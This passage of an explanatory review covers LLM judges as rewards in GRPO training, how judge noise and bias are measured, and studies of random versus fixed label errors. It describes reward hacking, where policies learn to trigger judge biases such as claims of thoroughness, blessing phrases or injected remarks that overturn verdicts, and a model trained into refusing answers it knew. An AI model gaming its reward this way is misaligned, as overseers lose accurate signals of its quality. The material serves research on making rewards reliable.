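# Noisy and Corrupted LLM Judges as Reward for Open-Ended Tasks, and What Comparison with Reference Responses Can Repair

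## How a judge's verdict becomes a reward, and how it can be wrong

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, and a scoring procedure gives each one a number, called the reward. The training program then adjusts the policy to make high-reward responses more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short program can compute the reward by comparing a final answer with a key or running code against tests.

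A travel plan, a short story or a piece of medical advice has no answer key. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, point out that a long research answer may combine several sources and take many valid forms, so word-for-word comparison with a reference answer is a poor measure of its quality. Training also usually produces too many responses for people to grade. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, assembled about 20,000 medical prompts for training and generated 16 responses per prompt, so one pass would produce about 320,000 responses. Developers therefore use a second language model, the judge, to score responses or choose between them. Any mistakes the judge makes become part of the reward.

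### One training step

Gunjal and colleagues use a typical set-up. Their policy is Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and their judge is OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, which differ because it draws each word at random from its own probabilities. The judge gives a verdict on every response, and code converts the verdicts into rewards between 0 and 1. The training algorithm calculates how far each response's reward is above or below the others and changes the policy's weights accordingly. The slightly changed policy then writes the next batch of responses.

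The algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains an extra network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and takes the average reward of the group, meaning all the responses to one prompt, as the expectation. For a group of G responses with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of response i is

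A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose a judge gives four responses 6, 7, 7 and 8 out of 10. The mean is 7, so the differences from it are −1, 0, 0 and +1. The average of their squares is 0.5, and the standard deviation is its square root, about 0.71. Dividing gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. (Software that computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G gets ±1.22.)

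In the update, each token (a word or piece of a word) gets the advantage of its response. The tokens of the fourth response become more probable, those of the first become less probable, and the two middle responses have no direct effect. To keep the change small, training clips the update once a token's probability has moved too far in a single round, and penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

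A judge that is one point too generous to every response does no harm, because subtracting the group's mean removes the extra point. Scores of 6.9, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1 produce the same advantages as 6, 7, 7 and 8, so a difference of a tenth of a point can affect the policy as much as a full point. Because each advantage depends on the whole group, an error in scoring either of the middle responses would change all four advantages. If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero. The calculation treats a deserved 8 and an undeserved 8 the same way. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, their review of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including responses it accepts wrongly.

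### Pointwise scores, pairwise verdicts and rubrics

The simplest verdict is a pointwise score, where the judge reads one response on its own and rates it, often from 1 to 10. Yang and colleagues object that these scores are hard to calibrate, since a 7 for one question need not mean the same quality as a 7 for another. GRPO partly solves this by comparing responses only within a prompt. Yang and colleagues also object that several responses to the same prompt may get nearly the same score, which GRPO cannot fix.

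A pairwise verdict is a choice of the better of two responses to the same prompt. The judge needs no scale for this, but its choice can depend on which response it reads first. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs every comparison in both orders and adds up the scores that each response receives. A trainer can use a response's win share, the fraction of its comparisons that it wins, as its reward. Suppose the judge compares all six pairs of the four responses from before. If it prefers one of the two 7s to the other and otherwise agrees with the scores, the win shares are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Training now pushes the policy away from one middle response and toward the other, which is useful if the judge's preference between them follows quality but otherwise adds noise.

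For a rubric reward, the judge works through a list of criteria specific to the prompt. Gunjal and colleagues have a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, with a reference answer as guide, and combine the verdicts as a weighted average:

r = (w_1·c_1 + … + w_k·c_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k)

Here c_j is 1 if the judge finds criterion j satisfied and 0 if not, and w_j is its weight: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall that the response should avoid. For example, a reply to a question about a painkiller might give the maximum daily dose (essential), keep to the point (optional) and avoid misinformation (pitfall), but omit a warning about drugs that a patient must not combine with it (important). The reward is then 2.2 / 2.9, or about 0.76. If the judge wrongly credits the missing warning, the reward rises to 1.

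One variant of the formula, used in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), also allows negative weights for faults and divides by the positive weights only. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which did best overall in their tests. On 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations, a policy trained this way scored 35.9%, against 23.9% for one trained on pointwise scores without a rubric. HealthBench is a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Because it grades by rubric, it may favour a policy trained on rubrics, but the method also gained, by a smaller margin, on multiple-choice science questions.

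The format of the verdicts affects training in ways that their accuracy does not predict. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. The ratings produced fewer tied rewards in all eight settings. With the larger of the two judges, GPT-OSS-20B, the ratings agreed less often with the majority verdict of three stronger models, yet they led to the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Several of those margins are no bigger than the spread between repeated runs, so the results suggest only that finer verdicts can make up for some loss of accuracy.

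### Intended reward, emitted reward and kinds of error

Gupta and Joshi distinguish the reward that the designer intends from the reward that the checker emits. When the verdict is a plain yes or no, a false positive is a reward for a bad response and a false negative is a refusal to reward a good one. For judges that give scores, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score as a sum:

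judge's score = true reward + bias + noise

They define reward hacking as training that drives up the bias term while the true reward stalls or falls. On open-ended tasks, nobody can observe the true reward directly, so researchers either study errors on tasks with a checkable answer, such as arithmetic, or evaluate the trained policy with a gold judge, a stronger judge not used in training. If the rubric leaves out something that matters, even a judge that applies it perfectly gives the wrong reward.

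The problem is older than language-model judges. Earlier systems took their reward from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between responses. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that when a policy optimized such a model for too long, the reward model's score kept rising while true quality fell.

How much damage a judge's error does depends largely on what causes the error to vary. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls an error random if it depends on nothing about the prompt or the response except the response's true quality. For example, a judge makes random errors if it gives the same cover letter a 6 on one call and an 8 on the next, and wavers just as much over any other letter of that quality. The policy cannot learn to cause or avoid these errors, so their rate stays constant during training.

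A systematic error is tied to some feature of the prompt or the response. For example, Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", which earned half the reward of an accepted answer. One judge, set to a strict threshold, rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. After training with this judge, a Llama model refused to give 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, on questions it had not been trained on, but it still gave the capital of Kazakhstan. Its knowledge was nearly intact, since it gave 94% of the refused capitals correctly when the words "I don't know" were blocked.

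That error worked against good responses. An exploitable error is a systematic error in a response's favour that the policy can learn to trigger. Suppose a judge gives higher marks to replies that end with a claim to be thorough and carefully researched. The policy can add that claim to any reply. A judge's preference for whichever response it reads first is also systematic, but the policy cannot exploit it because it doesn't control the order. Gupta and Joshi add that, in practice, the policy must produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Because a policy can learn to trigger some systematic errors and avoid others, error rates measured before training may not hold during it.

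Both weak and corrupted judges may make any of these types of error. A weak judge is too small or too poorly trained to tell good responses from bad ones reliably. For example, it may mark a reply about a child's fever as stating the temperature at which to call a doctor because the reply mentions a doctor. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison with a panel of leading models in which a weak judge erred mostly towards approval. Its false positives came to 10.3% and its false negatives to 6.8% on medical rubrics, compared with 19.8% and 4.4% on science rubrics.

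Such errors can also be systematic. Giving a judge all the criteria of a rubric in one call saves money compared with asking about each separately, but when Zhang, Li and colleagues did this with a three-billion-parameter judge, it marked more criteria as satisfied. The increase was much larger for criteria early or midway in the list than for those near the end. The verdicts of the larger GPT-OSS-20B changed far less.

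A corrupted judge gives some verdicts that are wrong in a patterned or deliberately injected way. Wang and colleagues build such judges on purpose. One judge scores the response against the rubric, a second checks for a chosen feature, and the reward rises by 0.5 whenever that feature is present. One such feature is a blessing phrase, so a health reply that ends by wishing the reader a long and happy life gets the bonus whatever its medical content. Because the researchers know what they added, they can track the clean and corrupted scores separately through training and see when they diverge.

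### Fixed anchors and peer comparison

A reward based on comparison also depends on which responses the judge compares each new response with. "Reference frame" is a working term for that set. Fixed anchors are a set that stays the same throughout training. *Tournament Style RL* describes a small collection of reference answers, gathered before training and ranked from worse to better. The judge matches every new response against them, and the reward is the share of matches that the response wins. In peer comparison, as in the tournaments of Yang and colleagues, the set consists of the other responses that the policy has just written for the same prompt, so it changes whenever the policy does. *ArenaRL* uses the term "quality anchor" for a response that the current policy writes by always choosing its most probable next word. That response also changes with the policy, so it belongs to peer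 comparison. The two frames also differ in what a trainer can learn from the reward curve. In peer comparison, if every response meets every other and there are no ties, the average win share in a group is exactly one half, however good the policy is. Against fixed anchors the average can rise, either because the responses are better or because the policy has learned to exploit the judge.

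## Measuring a judge's noise before training on it

A few hundred stored responses are enough to estimate many of a judge's errors before training starts. The responses should come from the policy itself, because GRPO relies on the judge to distinguish between one policy's responses to the same prompt, which may be close in quality. The checks that need no human labels come first because they are the cheapest.

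### Rescoring the same responses

The simplest check is to have the same judge grade the same response again with the same instructions. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a small test in which a judge graded ten worked solutions ten times each. Its repeated verdicts on the rubric criteria agreed 98.3% of the time.

Other judges are far less consistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare two responses of similar quality 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts disagreed with the majority verdict for their pair, and on 28% of the tasks more than a fifth did. The order of the two responses was shuffled, so these figures include some position effects. When the judges scored each response on its own, repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points out of 10. The average gap between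 the two responses was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, so a single score for each response would often rank them wrongly.

Lowering the judge's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, can make its verdicts more consistent but may not remove the noise. At temperature zero, the share of minority verdicts in Yagubyan's tests fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. In *RAR^2*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a judge was more stable when it always picked the most probable next word, as it would at temperature zero, but its agreement with human experts was more than 15% lower than when it sampled its words and reasoned at length.

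Exact repeats also don't show how wording affects the score. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) therefore compares the variance of a judge's scores over exact repeats with the variance over rephrased or reordered versions of the response that have the same meaning. If the second variance is larger, presentation moves the score more than chance does. This error is systematic, and the policy may learn whichever phrasing scores best. The wording of the judge's instructions matters too. Yagubyan wrote two equivalent sets of instructions, and the majority winner differed between them in 5 of 20 cases.

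### Comparing the judge's noise with the spread between responses

Half a point of noise in a judge's scores does little harm if the responses differ by three points, but it hides a difference of a tenth of a point. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) screen judges by comparing their noise with the differences between responses in *Thomson*, a report on a model that Thomson Reuters trained for legal, tax and news work.

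They take a fixed set of prompts with several responses each, and the judge scores every response K times. The rescoring variance, σ_judge², is the variance of one response's K scores (computed with K − 1), averaged over all responses. Training normally calls the judge only once per response. To imitate this, they draw one of the K scores at random for each response and compute the variance across the prompt's responses. The average of this variance over all draws and prompts is σ_adv², the spread of the advantages before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. It contains both the stable differences between responses, σ_comp², and the rescoring noise, so subtracting the noise leaves the signal:

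σ_adv² = σ_comp² + σ_judge²

SNR² = σ_comp² / σ_judge² = σ_adv² / σ_judge² − 1

A signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) near 1 means signal and noise are about equal, and a ratio near 0 means the apparent differences between responses are almost all noise.

In an invented example, a judge scores four responses to one prompt three times each and gives 5, 6, 7 to response A, 6, 7, 8 to B, 6, 7, 8 to C, and 7, 8, 9 to D. The averages are 6, 7, 7 and 8. The rescoring variance is 1, and drawing one score per response gives an average variance across the group (σ_adv²) of 1.33. SNR² is therefore 0.33 and SNR about 0.58, so three quarters of the variance that GRPO acts on is noise. If the averages stay the same but the repeated scores are only half a point apart, such as 5.5, 6, 6.5 for response A, the rescoring variance falls to 0.25 and σ_adv² to 0.83, and SNR rises to about 1.53. A real test needs many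 prompts, because four responses give only a rough estimate.

Chen and colleagues use the ratio to reject poor combinations of judge model, instructions, reasoning effort and number of criteria per call. They found that it helped predict whether a reward would improve during training, though they call it an imperfect diagnostic. They do not try to maximize it, and they check separately whether the judge agrees with experts.

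That separate check is essential because a stable bias counts as signal, so repeated scoring can't reveal it. Suppose the steadier judge in the example adds three points to response A because it is the longest. A's scores become 8.5, 9 and 9.5, and the SNR rises from 1.53 to 1.83 even though the judge now ranks the worst of the four responses first.

Yin and colleagues apply a similar test to each criterion of a rubric. If 8 of 16 responses pass a criterion, the judge may be certain about all 16, or it may be tossing a coin each time. One verdict per response cannot distinguish these cases. If q is the probability that the judge passes a given response, the variance of its verdicts splits into two parts:

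Var(verdict) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

The first part is stable difference between responses and the second is noise. Yin and colleagues collect five verdicts per response and estimate the probability that stable differences make up at least half the variance of the averaged verdicts. If that probability is too low, they leave the criterion out of the reward for that prompt. During training on HealthBench, more than 40% of the criteria gave unstable verdicts. A four-billion-parameter policy trained with this filter scored 49.7% on held-out HealthBench conversations. One whose reward averaged the repeated verdicts on every criterion scored 46.2%, so averaging alone did not remove all the harm from noise.

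### Swapping the order of a pair

A judge that gives pairwise verdicts should see every pair in both orders. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges this way at temperature zero. It counts the verdicts that change after a swap and measures position bias, which is how far the first position's win rate is from one half. Since each response in a pair appears first once, an unbiased judge scores zero.

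Qwen 3 8B had a position bias of 0.192, so one position won about 69% of the time. Yet it had the highest repeatability of any judge tested, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Flash also had high repeatability, at 0.988, with a smaller position bias of 0.125.

Both counts are necessary because a judge may favor the first response in some pairs and the second in others. GPT-4o mini had a position bias of only 0.047 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preferences, but swapping the responses changed 12.7% of its verdicts there. On JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers, swapping changed 38%. Some of these verdicts may have changed even without a swap, so a fair test compares these rates with how often verdicts change when the order stays the same.

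Swapping the order of two responses cannot reveal a judge's preference for a property of the responses themselves, such as length, because a judge that favours long replies will pick the longer one in either order. Norman and colleagues therefore also correlated each verdict with the difference in length and found correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges. However, they used a single set of instructions and existing responses, and a policy in training can write replies far longer than any in the test.

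### Counting ties and uniform groups

Two more measures can be computed from the rewards already assigned to each group, without extra judge calls. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang et al.) defines the tie rate as the share of response pairs in a group with identical rewards, averaged over groups. The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which all responses have the same reward. These groups provide no learning signal for GRPO.

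In their example, six of eight responses receive a reward of 0.8, one receives 0.6 and one receives 0, so 15 of the 28 pairs are tied (53.6%). GRPO would still assign nonzero advantages: +0.47 to each of the six top responses, −0.28 to the response with 0.6 and −2.56 to the response with 0. Training would push the model strongly away from the worst response but would not distinguish among the six best.

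A low tie rate doesn't prove that a judge is good, since random numbers would produce almost no ties. To see how such measures relate to training, Zhang and colleagues varied three parts of the judge's protocol one at a time. They changed the verdict from true or false to a rating from 0 to 10. They asked for a written critique before the verdict, after it or not at all. They also had the judge assess either one criterion per call or all of them together. For each protocol, they trained two small policies on medical and scientific questions with each of two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B. With two test sets per subject, this gave 16 comparisons for each change. GPT-OSS-120B served as the gold judge.

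They also measured stability on stored responses, using agreement across five repeated calls and the share of verdicts that stayed the same whether the instructions told the judge to be strict, neutral or lenient about evidence.

With the larger judge, ratings trained the better policy in seven of eight comparisons despite being less accurate. With the smaller judge, ratings were more accurate in three of four settings but trained the better policy in only three of eight comparisons, for a total of 10 of 16 across both judges.

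Ratings were also more stable than true-or-false verdicts on both measures in seven of eight settings, but part of that advantage comes from how the measures are calculated. A rating that moves by one point still counts as 90% agreement, while a verdict that changes counts as no agreement. The accuracy formula gives ratings similar partial credit, so neither measure compares the two formats on equal terms.

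Judging all criteria in one call was worse on most measures. It increased ties in seven of eight settings and uniform groups in all eight. It also lowered both accuracy and repeat agreement in seven settings, and gave the better policy in only 6 of 16 comparisons. In the most extreme case, with the smaller judge on science questions, uniform groups rose from 2.6% to 33.8%, but the policy's score on the held-out questions fell only from 0.516 to 0.494.

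The results for critiques show more clearly that these measures are not enough to determine which protocol trains best. Verdicts without a critique were the most repeatable, but asking for the critique after the verdict gave the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons. In one medical setting, dropping the critique raised the share of uniform groups from 6.2% to 38.8% without lowering either test score. Uniform groups waste computation, so a high share is worth investigating, but it does not by itself show that the policy will be worse.

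### Comparing verdicts with human labels

Finding out whether a judge is right requires an outside standard. People label a sample of responses as good or bad, ideally without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the builder computes Youden's J:

J = (share of good responses accepted) − (share of bad responses accepted)

J runs from −1 to 1, and a judge that guesses at random has a J of 0. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends J because, unlike plain agreement, it does not depend on how many of the responses are good. Suppose 90 of 100 responses are good. A judge that accepts everything agrees with the labels 90% of the time, but its J is 0. A judge that accepts 80% of good responses and 20% of bad ones agrees only 80% of the time, but its J is 0.6. When errors are random, J largely determines how well the policy can learn from the judge. Estimating J requires enough labeled responses of both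 kinds. With 100 good and 100 bad responses, a J of 0.6 has a margin of error of about ±0.11.

Published agreement figures are a poor substitute. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human choice 84.9% of the time, but its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was only 0.51. They attribute gaps of this size to chance agreement, but correcting for their own chance estimate of one third would lower 84.9% only to about 0.77. Much of the remaining gap may arise because the 84.9% excludes pairs that people called a tie. A judge's rank also depends on the test. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th of 21 by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, so the labels should come from the task the policy will train on.

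Comparing a judge's scores with human labels reveals errors that rescoring the same responses misses. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score again 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 92.3%, but LLaMA agreed less with people. On mathematics, its scores had a correlation of 0.03 with human ratings, compared with 0.51 for Qwen's. On writing, both correlations were below 0.16.

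*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, reaches the same conclusion, that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". On one of four sets of essays, its best judge came closer to the human scores than two trained raters came to each other, but on the other three it did not. In an exploratory comparison, subtracting each judge's average harshness or leniency narrowed the gap to human raters but did not close it. GRPO already cancels a constant harshness or leniency, so only the remaining error affects the policy.

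A single J can also hide where the errors are. Yue and Vance's strict judge, which rejected nearly all correct answers about the capitals of former states, could have had a high J over all questions. Computing J separately for short and long responses and for each topic helps, where there are enough labels. Stronger models can supply cheaper labels, as they did for Zhang and colleagues, but they may make the same mistakes as the judge. A weak judge's accuracy on stored responses still predicts training results poorly, because the policy moves towards responses that the judge gets wrong.

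### Adding an irrelevant remark

For the last check, the builder adds an evidence-free remark to the judge's prompt and counts how many correct verdicts become wrong. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) did this in *Grounded but Not Immune* with four judges that assessed AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as moving files or repairing software. The judges could inspect files and run code, and the tasks had independently known outcomes.

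Each judge assessed each item three times, and the majority counted as its verdict. It then assessed the item three more times with an added remark that contradicted that verdict. In the weak version, the speaker admits to only skimming the work but thinks the agent might not have finished. This remark overturned 11% of the initially correct verdicts, averaged over all judge-dataset pairs, or 8% when every item counted equally. The averages for individual judges ranged from 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 14% for Qwen3-235B. A confident remark attributed to a senior expert overturned 31%.

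Taking the majority of three reduces random variation but does not eliminate it, so some of the 11% may be unrelated to the remark. A builder can estimate that share by repeating the test with a neutral sentence of the same length.

Such a remark matters for training mainly if the policy can write it itself. Brown and colleagues found that a remark placed among the agent's own messages had roughly half the effect of one in the judge's instructions. On four of the five datasets, remarks claiming success also overturned fewer correct verdicts than remarks claiming failure, and only claims of success would help a policy. The exploitable part of the error is therefore probably smaller than the headline rates suggest. A builder can measure it directly by putting favourable remarks inside poor responses.

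An instruction to ignore earlier reviews reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, the instruction cut the share of correct verdicts that the confident remark overturned from 18% to 5%. It also cut the share of wrong verdicts that a remark corrected from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues knew which remark they would use when they wrote the instruction, but a policy in training may produce phrases that nobody tested.

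## Random errors: how much noise training tolerates

A judge whose errors are random still moves the policy in the right direction on average, provided it accepts good responses more often than bad ones. The errors shrink the average update by an amount that depends largely on Youden's J, the difference between those two acceptance rates.

### Why the signal shrinks by J

Suppose every response is either good or bad, and let r* be its true reward, 1 for good and 0 for bad. The judge accepts a share a of the good responses and a share b of the bad ones, so b is its false-positive rate and J = a − b. Since random errors depend only on true quality, every good response earns a on average and every bad one earns b. One formula covers both cases:

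average reward = b + J·r*

GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward. If a share g of the group is good, that mean is b + J·g on average, which leaves

average reward − average group mean = J·(r* − g)

The false-positive rate has dropped out. What remains is the difference that a perfect judge would have produced, multiplied by J.

For example, a judge that accepts 80% of good responses and 30% of bad ones has a J of 0.5. In a group of eight responses, two of them good, a perfect judge would give a mean reward of 0.25, with the good responses 0.75 above it and the bad ones 0.25 below. The imperfect judge gives good responses 0.8 on average and bad ones 0.3, for a mean of 0.425. The good responses are now 0.375 above the mean and the bad ones 0.125 below it, half as far as with the perfect judge.

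These are averages, and single groups look much worse. In a group, this judge typically accepts about two of the six bad responses and has a 36% chance of rejecting at least one of the two good ones. Training still works because the mistakes favour different kinds of response in different groups, so they mostly cancel over thousands of groups, while the push towards good responses adds up.

GRPO usually also divides by the group's standard deviation, σ, which is √(q(1 − q)) if the judge accepts a share q of all responses. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a large group the average advantage of a good response then exceeds that of a bad one by J/σ. With a quarter of the responses good, this gap is 2.31 for a perfect judge and 1.01 for the judge in the example, so noise shrinks it slightly more than J alone would suggest. The gap still has the same sign as J, so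 it is zero when J is zero and negative when the judge accepts bad responses more often than good ones.

Rad and colleagues use this gap to derive an equation for the share of bad responses over time. It predicts that the share falls towards zero whenever J is positive, though at a J of 0.5 this takes roughly twice as many steps as it would without noise.

That prediction assumes no penalty for drifting from the reference copy of the policy. With a penalty, training settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance, and noise weakens the effect of the reward. El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that training then settles at a strictly lower share of good responses. The size of the drop depends on the penalty weight. For a policy that starts with 25% good responses, their formula with a weight of 1 gives a final share of about 81% with a perfect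 judge and 48% with the judge in the example. With a weight of 0.1, both shares end above 99.9%.

### When a whole group's verdicts flip together

Some errors hit all the responses to a prompt at once. Suppose that with probability p every verdict in a group flips, so that each reward r_i becomes 1 − r_i. The mean flips too, every response ends up as far below the mean as it was above it, and the standard deviation stays the same. The advantages A become −A. On average, training therefore receives

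(1 − p)·A + p·(−A) = (1 − 2p)·A

With p at 0.2, the average signal is 60% of the clean one, and it disappears at p = 0.5.

A judge that flips each verdict separately with probability p has a J of (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. The two kinds of noise therefore weaken the average signal equally before division by the standard deviation, but they affect individual groups differently. In a group of eight responses with one good one, a perfect judge gives the good response an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. If the judge also accepts one bad response by mistake, both accepted responses get +1.73. At a flip rate of 10%, separate flips put at least one wrong verdict into 57% of such groups, while whole-group flips affect 10%.

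GRPO clips its updates, so once a token's probability has risen past a limit, typically 1.2 to 1.28 times its old value, a positive advantage has no further effect, but a negative one still pushes the probability down. Opposite verdicts that would otherwise cancel therefore leave a net pull back towards the previous policy. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, derive an exact expression for this pull, and Rad and colleagues show that it is negligible when the steps are small.

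### Controlled noise in programming tasks

Researchers can inject noise at a known rate in programming tasks, because unit tests give nearly correct verdicts that can then be corrupted. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps, with eight responses per problem and no drift penalty. They flipped test verdicts at random, repeated every setting five times, and measured accuracy with clean tests on 594 other problems. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of these.

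| J | Bad programs accepted | Good programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J matters, as the theory predicts. Training with a judge whose J was 0.7 produced almost three quarters of the gain from clean rewards. A judge no better than a coin toss produced almost no gain, and one only slightly worse than a coin toss made the model's performance collapse. The collapse may be partly an artefact, because responses that hit the length limit automatically got zero reward, and Rad and colleagues suspect that this pushed the true J even lower. The runs were also too short to show whether the policies trained on noisy rewards would eventually have caught up.

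The two settings with a J of 0.3 ended 1.4 points apart, with false positives doing more harm. Rad and colleagues link this to long-run convergence speeds, but their formulas predict faster convergence for the judge without false negatives, which did worse. The gap J/σ fits the result better. At the starting accuracy of about 13%, it is 1.56 for the judge that never accepts a bad program and 0.68 for the one that never rejects a good program. When good programs are rare, a judge without false positives accepts few programs, so each accepted one stands out sharply from its group. These figures assume large groups. With eight responses, the difference shrinks to about a quarter but keeps the same direction. For a policy that already succeeds 87% of the time, the formula predicts that random false negatives do more harm. False positives become more dangerous when the policy can learn to trigger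 them.

Plesner and colleagues tested how the arrangement of errors matters. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, sampled 16 responses per problem, and used the share of tests passed as the reward. They flipped verdicts at a rate of 10% in one of four ways: every verdict for all 16 responses together, one test's verdict for all 16 responses, all three verdicts for one response, or single verdicts independently.

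Errors shared by the whole group barely lowered the final score on 90 other problems, which was 0.884 without noise, 0.883 when whole groups flipped and 0.881 when one test flipped for everyone. The score fell further, to 0.863, when single responses flipped and to 0.852 when single verdicts did. Most of these settings had only two runs. A second model, GLM4 9B, also did worse when errors affected single responses rather than the whole group, but flipping single responses hurt it more than flipping single verdicts.

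Whole-group flips are also the only form of noise that Plesner and colleagues varied over a wide range. The score, averaged over two late evaluations, fell from 0.890 without noise to 0.884 at a 20% flip rate, 0.870 at 30% and 0.806 at 40%. At 50% it was 0.355, below the untrained model's 0.487, and results varied widely between runs. At 20%, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The policy trained at 40% was less likely than the clean policy to solve a problem in a single attempt, but it solved as many problems when given 16 attempts.

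A language-model judge that is wrong 30% of the time may do more harm than these figures suggest. A judge that scores each response in a separate call makes separate errors, which are the more harmful kind. Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time a problem came up again, so no wrong verdict persisted. The noise didn't affect the penalty for answers without a code block, so even the noisiest runs kept some correct feedback.

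When language models that predicted whether each test would pass replaced the unit tests, the outcome depended heavily on the judge. The best score was 0.900 with clean tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct verdicts, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong ones. With the smaller judge, the score peaked early and then declined while the judge's reward kept rising. Random errors would not produce that pattern, which suggests that the policy had found something to exploit. There was only one training run per judge.

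### Why fixed wrong labels do more damage

Zhu and Kang (2026) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, which examines a different kind of error. Earlier work had reported that a model could learn mathematics almost as well from an answer key containing only wrong answers. Zhu and Kang checked that key and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, some because a problem had several valid answers and others because the checking software did not recognize an equivalent form.

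They removed those cases, which left 12,769 problems labeled with wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced. Training the same model on these labels made it about 9 points less accurate on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, than training it on correct labels. This was no better than rewarding any answer the model put in the required box. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, averaged over several tests.

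The wrong labels were answers the model already tended to give, so it earned 149% more reward on them than on the correct labels, and training reinforced its existing mistakes.

Computing J separately for each question explains the damage. Suppose half the questions have a wrong answer key, the policy does equally well on both halves, and a fifth of its incorrect answers match the wrong key. Over all questions, the checker accepts 50% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones, which gives a fairly good J of 0.4. On the questions with a wrong key, it accepts no correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, so J is −0.2. The policy gets worse on those questions every time they appear, and repetition doesn't cancel the error. A rubric with a mistaken criterion would have the same effect on an open-ended task.

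Human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries, and found that 372 needed correcting. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters did 5.7% to 12.1% better after training on the corrected version.

In their review, Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of these results by separating random flips from persistent wrong labels. They discuss work by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, close to the 75.9% it reached without noise. At 50%, learning stopped, as expected when J is zero. El Mansouri and colleagues, by contrast, report losses of up to 30.7 points from random flips, but they trained for a fixed time with a drift penalty and no clipping. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points.

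J does not fully explain how well training works. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of its rewards, although J was still 0.4. Yet Rulin Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points with random rewards, where J is zero, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi list three competing explanations: clipping may amplify habits from earlier training, the model may have seen the test problems before, or strong models may improve under many kinds of training. The gain mostly vanished on newer problems and on other model families. Anyone testing a judge should therefore also train a policy on random verdicts. If random verdicts produce the same improvement, that improvement is no evidence that the judge helped.

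### Random errors in the labels that train a judge

Random errors can also enter earlier, in the human choices used to train a reward model. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran one of the few controlled noise studies on open-ended text, using 160,800 pairs of replies from conversations between people and an assistant. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected replies in 10% to 50% of the pairs, trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the result, and tested them on 8,552 unaltered pairs.

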